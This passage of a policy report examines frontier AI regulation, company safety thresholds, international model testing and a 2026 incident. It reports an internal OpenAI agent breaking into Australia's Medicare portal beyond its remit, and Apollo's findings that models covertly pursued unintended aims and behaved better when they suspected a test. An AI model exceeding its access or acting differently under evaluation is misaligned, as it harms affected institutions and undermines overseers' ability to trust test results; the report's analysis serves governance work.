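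*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the statute as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws, sets two tiers of duties. Any developer that trains a model above the law's compute threshold must publish a short transparency report and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident in which a model helps make a weapon, commits a serious crime unsupervised or evades control. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but had no revenue would not have to do so, however capable its model.

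New York's RAISE Act originally also covered distilled models whose compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such clause and copies California's definitions almost word for word. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes. New York still goes further than California in at least two respects. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers cannot operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that names their main owners and a contact person. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes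 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

In South Korea, a model has to meet all three criteria, according to Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Its developer must then assess risks every quarter, using a group independent of the development team, and send documents to the science ministry within three months. These duties are fairly demanding, but the fines are trivial, at 30 million won (about $20,000). IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* adds that only three breaches lead to a fine, and neglecting a risk assessment is not one of them. A developer that neglected an assessment could be fined only if the ministry ordered it to correct the problem and it ignored the order. The ministry is also deferring most fines for at least the first year, except in cases of serious harm, according to the US International Trade Administration's guide for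 exporters, *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

Accounts of the Chinese framework conflict. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy article that reported a separate Chinese tier for advanced systems puts it near 10²⁶ FLOP. But *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) mentions no compute figure in its detailed account of the framework, which the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 released in September 2025. SESEC's summary for European standards experts, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, doesn't mention one either. Both describe a system that grades risks by level of intelligence, type of use and scale of use, and SESEC lists five grades from low to extremely serious. Under this system, a modest model in a power station could be graded as riskier than a stronger one in a chat app. The Geneva Centre's figure is therefore doubtful, at least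 for this document.

### What a compute figure catches

Developers can use the formula C = 6ND to estimate the compute for a training run before they start it. C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes roughly four more.

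For a model with 400 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the sum is:

C = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is almost five times the EU threshold and slightly less than half the threshold in California, New York and South Korea. EU law therefore presumes that this model carries systemic risk, but California's SB 53 does not class it as a frontier model. SB 53 places no obligations on a developer that has never trained or begun training a model above the state's threshold of 10²⁶. A model with the same number of parameters would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold.

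Distillation weakens a trigger like this because most of the compute goes into training the larger model. Suppose a second developer trains a model with 30 billion active parameters on 5 trillion tokens, many of them written by the larger model. The formula gives 9 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fiftieth of the larger model's compute and far below every figure in the table. The small model will not match the larger one in everything, but it can come close on the subjects covered by the larger model's outputs. If those include laboratory protocols, the small model can reach the public with some of the larger one's dangerous knowledge, and none of these laws would require a test first unless the European Commission stepped in.

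California and New York do count the compute used for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training rewards its successes. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics, coding or hacking with much less compute than the original training run took. The developer in the example could use another 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning and still finish at 7.2 × 10²⁵, below the 10²⁶ threshold.

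None of these figures includes the compute used to run the finished model. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. Running the example model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so having it write ten million tokens about one problem takes roughly 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of its training compute. An attacker can therefore get extra ability from the model, within limits, that the developer never documented.

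Critics of compute thresholds would rather regulate how systems perform. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, makes this argument and calls the Korean threshold a blunt obligation. Defenders can answer that nobody can measure a model's performance before it exists, whereas developers have to budget compute in advance. Pinsent Masons points to the same reasoning in the EU law's preamble. California's legislators also told the state's technology department to consider, in its annual review of the definitions, whether developers can tell early that the law covers them and whether outsiders can check.

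On this view, the compute threshold only determines which developers must test for danger, and the test results show whether they found any. The EU rule fits that description fairly well because its threshold can be raised or lowered. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the list of covered models should change with the state of the art and with society's adaptation to stronger models. In a statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, the EU code of practice's drafters say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties, and warn that the 10²⁵ threshold may soon stop fitting that aim.

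The defence works for the largest new models. It is much weaker for small models that reach last year's frontier, because a model's help with a pathogen is just as dangerous after a better model exists. California's legislators partly concede this in the preamble to SB 53, where they write that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need another law. The Commission's power to designate smaller models is the only remedy in these laws, and it depends on someone noticing the model in time.

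### Where the companies draw the line

Companies write their own policies about what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finds that capability thresholds have become the most common kind of threshold in these policies. The Forum concedes that capability is only an indirect sign of risk, but says it is more closely linked to risk than compute is.

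The table gives the main thresholds in each policy, in simplified form.

| Developer and version | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meaningful help for novices with known threats | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Like giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Significant help for people with basic technical training | No formal threshold | Automates an entry-level researcher's remote work |
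| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Uplift for actors with low to medium resources | Uplift for high-impact attacks | Substantially speeds up AI progress |
| Meta, version 2 | Small groups with low or moderate skill can make known weapons | Much cheaper break-ins, or finding flaws that take experts a month | New abilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them |
| xAI, August 2025 | Answers 1 in 20 restricted questions or more | No number | No number |
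| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, 2025 | Warning line and red line | Warning line and red line | Warning line and red line |

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) listed the American companies' policies in force late that year, but two have since changed substantially. Meta has rewritten its policy, and the table uses the new version. According to Samadi's *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, Anthropic now organises its policy around safety roadmaps and recurring risk reports, and has dropped an earlier pledge to pause.

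If a test shows that a model without any safeguards gives a biology graduate substantial help in making a known pathogen, OpenAI puts the model in its "High" category and needs adequate safeguards before releasing it. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also rates such a model as high-risk, and allows deployment only after Meta has checked that its safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower".

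At xAI the same finding would trigger nothing by itself. Its threshold in 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), was an answer rate of less than 1 in 20 on restricted biology and chemistry questions. This measures how often the model refuses, not how much it knows, so a model with expert knowledge of pathogens passes if it answers 4% of the restricted questions. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) adds that the safeguards in xAI's policy did not correspond to its thresholds, although its Grok 4 model had filters for biological and chemical weapons.

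The policies differ more on hacking. If a model can do a month of an expert team's work finding and exploiting serious flaws in popular software, Meta must treat it as high-risk, and OpenAI would probably have to as well. Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal cyber threshold, so the company could decide case by case which safeguards to add. xAI had no numerical threshold for cyber capabilities.

The AI research thresholds are the hardest to compare, because the companies worry about different consequences. The ability to do the work of a junior AI researcher would alone have put a model over Anthropic's 2025 threshold, which called for stronger security and a written argument that the model's own goals did not pose an unacceptable risk. At OpenAI, the equivalent "High" level mainly required better protection against theft. Meta treats automated research as dangerous only when it outpaces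 the company's ability to evaluate new models.

Thresholds for loss of control are even less mature. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 describes levels of reasoning at which a model could undermine human control, but calls them exploratory and gives no explicit criteria for when the risk is acceptable. xAI required its models to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. A numerical threshold makes a policy easier to check, but a model could meet this one while lying in 49% of such tests, which is too often to consider it reliably under control.

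The Chinese row describes a framework from a research laboratory and a safety consultancy. It calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release when a model crosses the warning line, and for suspending development or deployment when a model crosses the red line. The Geneva Centre reports that the framework also requires tests for extreme risks before release. DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose products are popular, have no obligation to use it.

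OpenAI said in its April 2025 policy that it might adjust its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first announce the change and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but the clause still creates a coordination gap because the least careful developer can influence the safeguards of a more careful one.

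### What happened to the Seoul promises

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to set risk thresholds, explain how they would stay below them, and publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks below those thresholds.

Ten of the sixteen original signatories had published safety policies by around the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models. It lists twelve developers in total, and the other two, Magic and NVIDIA, joined the commitments later. The six original signatories not listed are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Emirati Technology Innovation Institute and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline.

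The Future of Life Institute's late 2025 comparison of eight developers found no published safety framework at three of them, the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. Only Zhipu AI had signed the Seoul commitments, so the other two had not broken a promise. But whether a company signed hardly matters to someone looking for a model without safeguards, and all three publish the weights of capable models.

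Publishing a framework is the easiest commitment to verify. The promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks can't be mitigated has never had a clear public test, because no signatory has announced that it has such a model. The wording has softened in places. Meta's first framework called for stopping development if a risk was critical, but the same row in its new framework is headed "Develop with Mitigations". Meta still says it will continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", so the practical difference may be small, but Meta decides what is acceptable.

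California has made part of the Seoul promise compulsory. Large developers there must now publish a framework, define thresholds in it and follow it. New York's attorney general will be able to seek penalties from a company that fails to comply with its own framework. Neither state's law specifies where the thresholds should be. A strict policy therefore carries more legal risk than a vague one, which gives lawyers a reason to recommend vague language. The ban on misleading statements limits this, but a company can still promise little without misleading anyone.

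### Standards without a pass mark

When laws use general words such as "adequate" or "acceptable", technical standards usually supply the detail, as they do in electrical safety. A committee of engineers, companies and officials agrees on a method or a limit, and regulators and customers then refer to it.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI. A proposal usually takes about three years to pass through working drafts, committee drafts and votes by national standards bodies. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023 and sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor can certify that a company has a process for assessing risks, but the certificate doesn't mean that any particular model is safe.

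CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write standards that have more legal effect. A company that follows one of these standards is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers, once the Commission has accepted the standard and published its reference. In 2023 the Commission asked the two bodies for a set of AI standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Most of that work concerns specific uses of AI, such as hiring or medical devices, rather than the dangerous abilities of general-purpose models.

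For frontier models, the EU relies for now on its code of practice, which the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Obligations under AI Act* describes as voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They then define their own levels of acceptable risk, which the code requires them to explain.

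TC260 works much faster. It published the first version of its governance framework in September 2024 and a draft plan for the standards to implement it four months later. Some standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force within about another nine months. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks ten days after releasing Framework 2.0. A national committee can move quickly because it does not need the votes of dozens of countries. Sheehan and Singer also expect China to turn guidance into binding rules faster than the United States.

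China also shows that a standards body can set numerical limits for AI. A 2024 TC260 document said a chatbot should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought not to answer. The questions mainly covered forbidden political content, violence and discrimination. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), expresses doubt that China can enforce the stricter measures while its companies compete fiercely.

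None of these bodies has published a pass mark for an extreme risk, such as how much help with a pathogen is too much. Politics explains some of this, but so does the state of the science. A pass mark is only useful if different laboratories get about the same result when they test the same model, and Sheehan and Singer call the measurement science immature both in China and elsewhere. Delay also matters more for AI than for electrical plugs, because a standard that takes three years to write would have to anticipate models several generations ahead or describe dangerous abilities in terms that don't depend on current technology.

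### Are the major powers converging?

The Geneva Centre's article claims that the major powers are beginning to agree on the gravest risks, and that a rough consensus is forming around a compute range of about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The claim draws on Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), the report that proposes a global compact.

There is good evidence for a shared list of dangers. SB 53 names weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade control, and the EU code covers the same dangers. China's Framework 2.0 adds a discussion of nuclear, biological and chemical knowledge and puts human control first among its principles. A Chinese expert told China Daily that the new version aligned further with international norms. Sheehan and Singer are more cautious, noting that the framework covers nearly thirty risks, that control of political content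 has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and that the framework does not lay the groundwork for any specific international agreement.

The agreement on compute is much weaker. Legislators did not arrive at 10²⁶ independently in the three laws that use it. President Biden used the same figure in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, and New York copied California. The Geneva Centre also cites a US congressional bill with a comparable threshold, but it was only a discussion draft. The EU figure is ten times lower than 10²⁶ and falls outside the proposed band. To adopt the band, the EU would have to drop its presumption for models like the one in the worked example, and China would have to add a compute figure, which its framework appears to lack.

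Governments have barely begun to agree on the most important decision, how capable a model must be before its developer has to hold it back, because hardly any of them has taken a position. They have left the decision to companies, whose answers differ. Two officials can agree that AI must not help terrorists build biological weapons and still disagree about whether a particular model does. An international agreement that listed the dangers and set a compute threshold would not resolve that disagreement.

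The Strategic Foresight Group proposes a way to regulate frontier models without relying on the few countries that build them. Countries that import AI could set safety conditions for every system sold in their markets, wherever its developer is based. The idea is realistic because the EU and South Korea already apply their rules to foreign developers. A group of large importers could adopt a common capability threshold without waiting for the US or China. These conditions would do little about models whose weights anyone can download for free. For models that companies sell, importers would need test results that they all trusted.

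## Who tests frontier models, and does a result count abroad?

A country that imports a frontier model relies mostly on tests that someone else ran. The developer tests the model first. A safety institute or private evaluator may test it next, but it may also get no further testing. An American company training a model to sell in Europe and Asia, for example, would test it first and may be the only one to do so.

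### One model, several examiners

No government has a right to test a frontier model during training. If the model is going to pass the EU's compute threshold, the company has to tell the European Commission, but it doesn't have to send the model.

The first outsiders to use a new frontier model are usually testers invited by the company. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside teams early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Outside teams tested GPT-5's ability to plan laboratory work, attack computer systems and subvert oversight, among other things. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported that outside testers of o3 had received both early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch. Testers need both because early checkpoints give them more time, but later training can add abilities that those checkpoints lacked.

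Before release, the company can also show the model to the American safety institute. Originally called the AI Safety Institute, it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 set up the voluntary scheme, which allows up to 30 days' access. The order focuses on cybersecurity and explicitly rejects compulsory licensing or approval, as the Geneva Centre for Security Policy notes, so the company can decline. But an informal government request can delay a release as effectively as a law. OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to.

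Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also relies on voluntary agreements with companies for early access to their models. It has no legal power to demand a model or block its release, so a company that expected an embarrassing result could refuse access. Companies cooperate partly because AISI's staff find weaknesses that the companies want to know about.

The EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has the strongest legal powers of the three. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents. If these don't settle the matter, or if its scientific panel issues an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The evaluators' access may extend to the source code. The Commission can then require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European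 market. But the EU has no approval stage, so the company can release a model without waiting for the AI Office. Withdrawal works for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it does very little about weights that people have already downloaded.

China is the only one of these powers that requires companies to complete a regulatory check before launch. Under rules from 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment of most public chatbots and register them with the internet regulator before releasing them. The assessment mainly covers forbidden content. Bodies such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance test for extreme risks, but they are not regulators and can't stop another developer from releasing a model. The American model in this example would not go through the Chinese check, because the leading American companies do not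 offer their models in China.

| Tester | When it can see the model | Access | Can it delay release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees | Whatever the developer agrees to | Not by law, but officials have asked for delays |
| AISI (UK) | Before release, if the developer agrees | Whatever the developer agrees to | No |
| EU AI Office | Mainly after release | Can extend to source code | No, but it can restrict or withdraw a model afterwards |
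| Chinese internet regulator | Before public launch in China | The company's assessment and a trial of the service | Yes, mainly over content |
| Private evaluators | During training or before release, by invitation | Set by contract | No |

Most other governments get no access to a new model before its public release. Zeng and colleagues found that most of the 24 countries they studied were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance. A government can set up an AI office in a few months, but finding people who can test whether a model could help someone misuse a pathogen takes much longer. These countries would gain the most if test results from the UK or US counted there too.

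### A network for measurement

Ten governments have pooled their knowledge of AI testing since November 2024 through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), originally the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

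Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, reported that some members of the Network blocked a change to its name in July 2025, after the American and British institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names. They accepted a new name at a meeting in San Diego that December. A British government press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presented the new name as part of a renewed focus on the science of measurement, with the UK as coordinator. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, promised that its staff would use the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

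The Network can't require developers to hand over their models or require members to act on test results. Its members have not announced a common budget, so the work depends on what each institute can spare. China launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, but the Network gives Chinese and Western testers no official place to compare methods. The exchange on testing that Bessent proposed before the Shenzhen summit would have provided one.

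In July 2026 the Network finished its first agreed guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026). An automated evaluation gives a model a set of questions and uses software, often another model, to grade the answers. The guide sensibly advises new evaluators to decide in advance what the test should measure, check the automatic grader against human judgement, and keep questions private so that developers can't train on them.

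The guide leaves out most of the tests that matter for extreme risks, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents that use tools, assessments by domain experts, uplift studies, and "propensity" tests of how a model tends to behave. It also gives no advice on interpreting results, so a tester could follow the guide and still not know whether a score meant that a model was dangerous. The guide covers the easiest kind of test to standardise, which is reasonable for a first attempt. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promises further work, particularly on agents.

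### Three joint tests

The institutes have also tested models together. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and whether it invented facts when it should have kept to a given text.

The second exercise, published in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders and six other members as contributors, but does not list the United States. The testers gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts concerned privacy, violent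 and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI grader, compared with human reviewers, both varied with the language and the type of harm. A government that tests only in English therefore can't assume that its results hold in countries where people use other languages.

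The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cyberattacks. The institutes used public benchmarks and were more interested in learning how to run such tests than in the models' scores. None of the three exercises covered biological weapons or loss of control.

### How the set-up changes the score

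A little arithmetic shows how two competent institutes can disagree about the same model. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will record a success 10% of the time. If another institute allows ten independent attempts and counts the task as solved when any of them works, the chance is:

1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The second institute reports 65% for the same model and task. In practice, a model often fails repeatedly for the same reason, so attempts are not fully independent and the true difference would usually be smaller. Besides the number of attempts, testers also choose the prompt, the tools, the time limit and how long the model may reason.

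Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance, and NAAIMES warns that an evaluator who does it badly can significantly misjudge what a model can do. The guide recommends that evaluators always grade the same way but allows them to prompt models differently, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look weak. This is good scientific advice, but two institutes can both follow it and get different scores. The guide also leaves open whether a version of a test that uses less computing power counts as good practice. An institute with a small budget will want it to count, and will tend to underestimate what dangerous models can do.

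Other countries can't check a test result without seeing the questions, even if the method is fully documented. CAISSI and the company Scale AI built DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that someone could ask for good or bad purposes. FedScoop reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They typically answered around half of the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. When a model recognised that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered anyway. With 600 questions, the top score has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way from chance alone, which is small compared with the effects of how the test is set up. Scale keeps the data private because developers could otherwise train their models on it, so a foreign regulator would have to trust both the 67% score and the judgement that these were the right questions.

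Biology tests may themselves be dangerous, because a good test of whether a model can help with a pathogen includes correct answers, and a collection of those is something like a manual. In a paper that AISI summarises, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would still withhold successful jailbreaks and test data on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. Governments can also classify such tests. Allies with old intelligence ties can sometimes share classified material, but countries such as Kenya or Brazil will probably receive only the conclusion, without the evidence.

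A model can also behave differently when it notices that it is being tested. Apollo Research has long tested OpenAI's models for "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to several joint studies with OpenAI. In one, from September 2025, the researchers trained o3 not to act covertly, and covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across their test scenarios. But the models' written reasoning showed that they often suspected a test, and the researchers found that this suspicion itself reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use. The same problem affects comparisons between countries, because a model may recognise one institute's test environment but not another's, and so appear safer in the first.

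These difficulties are larger for agents than for chatbots. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation.

### No one has agreed to accept a foreign result

Mutual recognition means that a test or certificate accepted in one country counts in another. The EU and the United States recognize each other's inspections of medicine factories, so European officials rely on an American inspection report instead of flying out to inspect the same factory. They agreed to this only after each side had examined the other's inspectors over several years. Those examinations were possible because both sides already had detailed rules for how a factory should make medicines.

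Countries have no agreement to recognise each other's test results for frontier models, and no common rulebook on which to base one. The AI Act allows the EU to recognise foreign certifiers under an international agreement, but this applies to products such as medical devices and hiring software, which may need a certificate. General-purpose models don't go through certification. The EU's code of practice calls for model evaluations to be valid and reproducible, so a company could submit a British or American result as part of its evidence, and the AI Office would decide how much weight to give it.

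The American and British AI safety institutes have come closest to accepting each other's test results. They signed a partnership in April 2024, and later that year they jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release. Each institute learned from the other's findings, but neither government promised to accept the other's conclusions.

### What outside evaluators have received

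In September 2026, after that summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Later that month, they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, NVIDIA and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The signatories promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR. The accord is voluntary, and no foreign government or Chinese developer is a party to it.

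More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had already published conditions for making such access credible. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), they asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose the limits of their access, and have no other significant business with the company.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI so far. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun work. Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions,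 which METR can object to in public.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the consulting firm's evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture for this work and that the two have been commercial partners since December 2025. The partnership is hard to reconcile with the open letter's condition on other business.

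OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo has six people at the company for four months to look for signs that models subvert their own safeguards. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's monitors may have missed. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, is reviewing tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four assessors good choices but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

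Transluce agrees about the access, describing its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* as "not comparable" to an employee's. The pilot began in early December and lasts six weeks. OpenAI approved the individual staff members and decides on each request for more access. Transluce can read the models' raw reasoning, takes no payment and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. But it is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public would not learn from Transluce about a model like the unreleased one in the Hugging Face breach. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, but no government is listed as a recipient.

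Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, includes these criticisms and OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

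Time may be as serious a limit as access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. More time would help a lot, but these arrangements would still inform the company first, the public second and foreign regulators only incidentally.

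### Should there be one shared regime?

Governments have strong practical reasons to share tests. If 30 governments each tested a model for 30 days, one after another, testing would take about two and a half years. If they worked in parallel, the developer would have to support 30 teams at once, and there are not enough experts to staff them. A shared testing system would also make it harder for a developer to choose a lenient tester.

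The objections are serious too. Every institute that receives an unreleased model is another place it could be stolen from, which is especially worrying if that version has no safeguards. Companies worry about trade secrets, and Reuters reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what their reviewers could publish. For the regime to be worth much, governments would also have to share their best tests, and widely shared questions soon end up in training data.

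NIST has a partial answer to the last problem. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a scheme from July 2026 in which outside experts submit test questions, NIST runs models on them in a closed environment, and the experts receive the scores. The model's developer never sees the questions. The first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety, but an institute could use the same design to test for dangerous abilities. A foreign government would still have to trust whoever ran the closed environment with its questions, and most would refuse to share classified ones.

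The best reason for caution about accepting test results from abroad is that governments might settle on weak tests. Ten friendly governments took more than a year and a half to agree on their first guide, and it covers only the easiest tests. If they accepted each other's results on such tests, a model that one country's testers wrongly passed could enter every market. Separate national tests are wasteful, but one country's tests can catch problems that another's miss.

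Governments could avoid much of this by recognising each other's findings of danger but not each other's passes. When an institute gets a model to do something dangerous, it shows that the model can do it, even if testers abroad fail to get the same result. A pass is much weaker evidence, because the testers may have tried too little or the model may have detected the test and behaved differently. Under this rule, a credible finding of danger in one country would oblige the others to investigate before they allowed sales to continue. Each country could still run stricter tests of its own.

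A government might abuse the rule by raising an alarm to keep out a foreign competitor, so other institutes would need to see enough of the evidence to reproduce the finding under secure conditions. The US and Chinese governments would be unlikely to accept that from each other today. The ten members of NAAIMES could try the rule first, since it doesn't require them to agree on a common test or a pass mark.

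## Who must be told when an AI system causes harm across borders?

Tests before release miss some dangers and can themselves cause harm. When either happens, people outside the company depend on someone to warn them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website and into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The people affected and the wider public were warned in very different ways.

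### The Medicare break-in

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, publishes statistics about it through a web portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. In Australian eastern time, the main events were:

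- 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. (still 18 June in the United States): an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in, during a review of past training and evaluation runs.
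- 10 September, 2.42 a.m.: OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public.
- 11 September, 2.12 p.m.: agency staff found the email in their daily check of the inbox.
- 15 September: the agency confirmed the vulnerability and, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency.
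- 19 September: the news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.
- 24 September: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach.

OpenAI's notice came 83 days after the break-in by Australian dates. Albanese's figure of 84 starts from the American date.

The damage was small. OpenAI told the agency that its agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and the agent's contacts with three other agencies "entirely normal". One of those contacts looks less normal in the later timeline, which shows that the agent had sought non-public data from the Institute.

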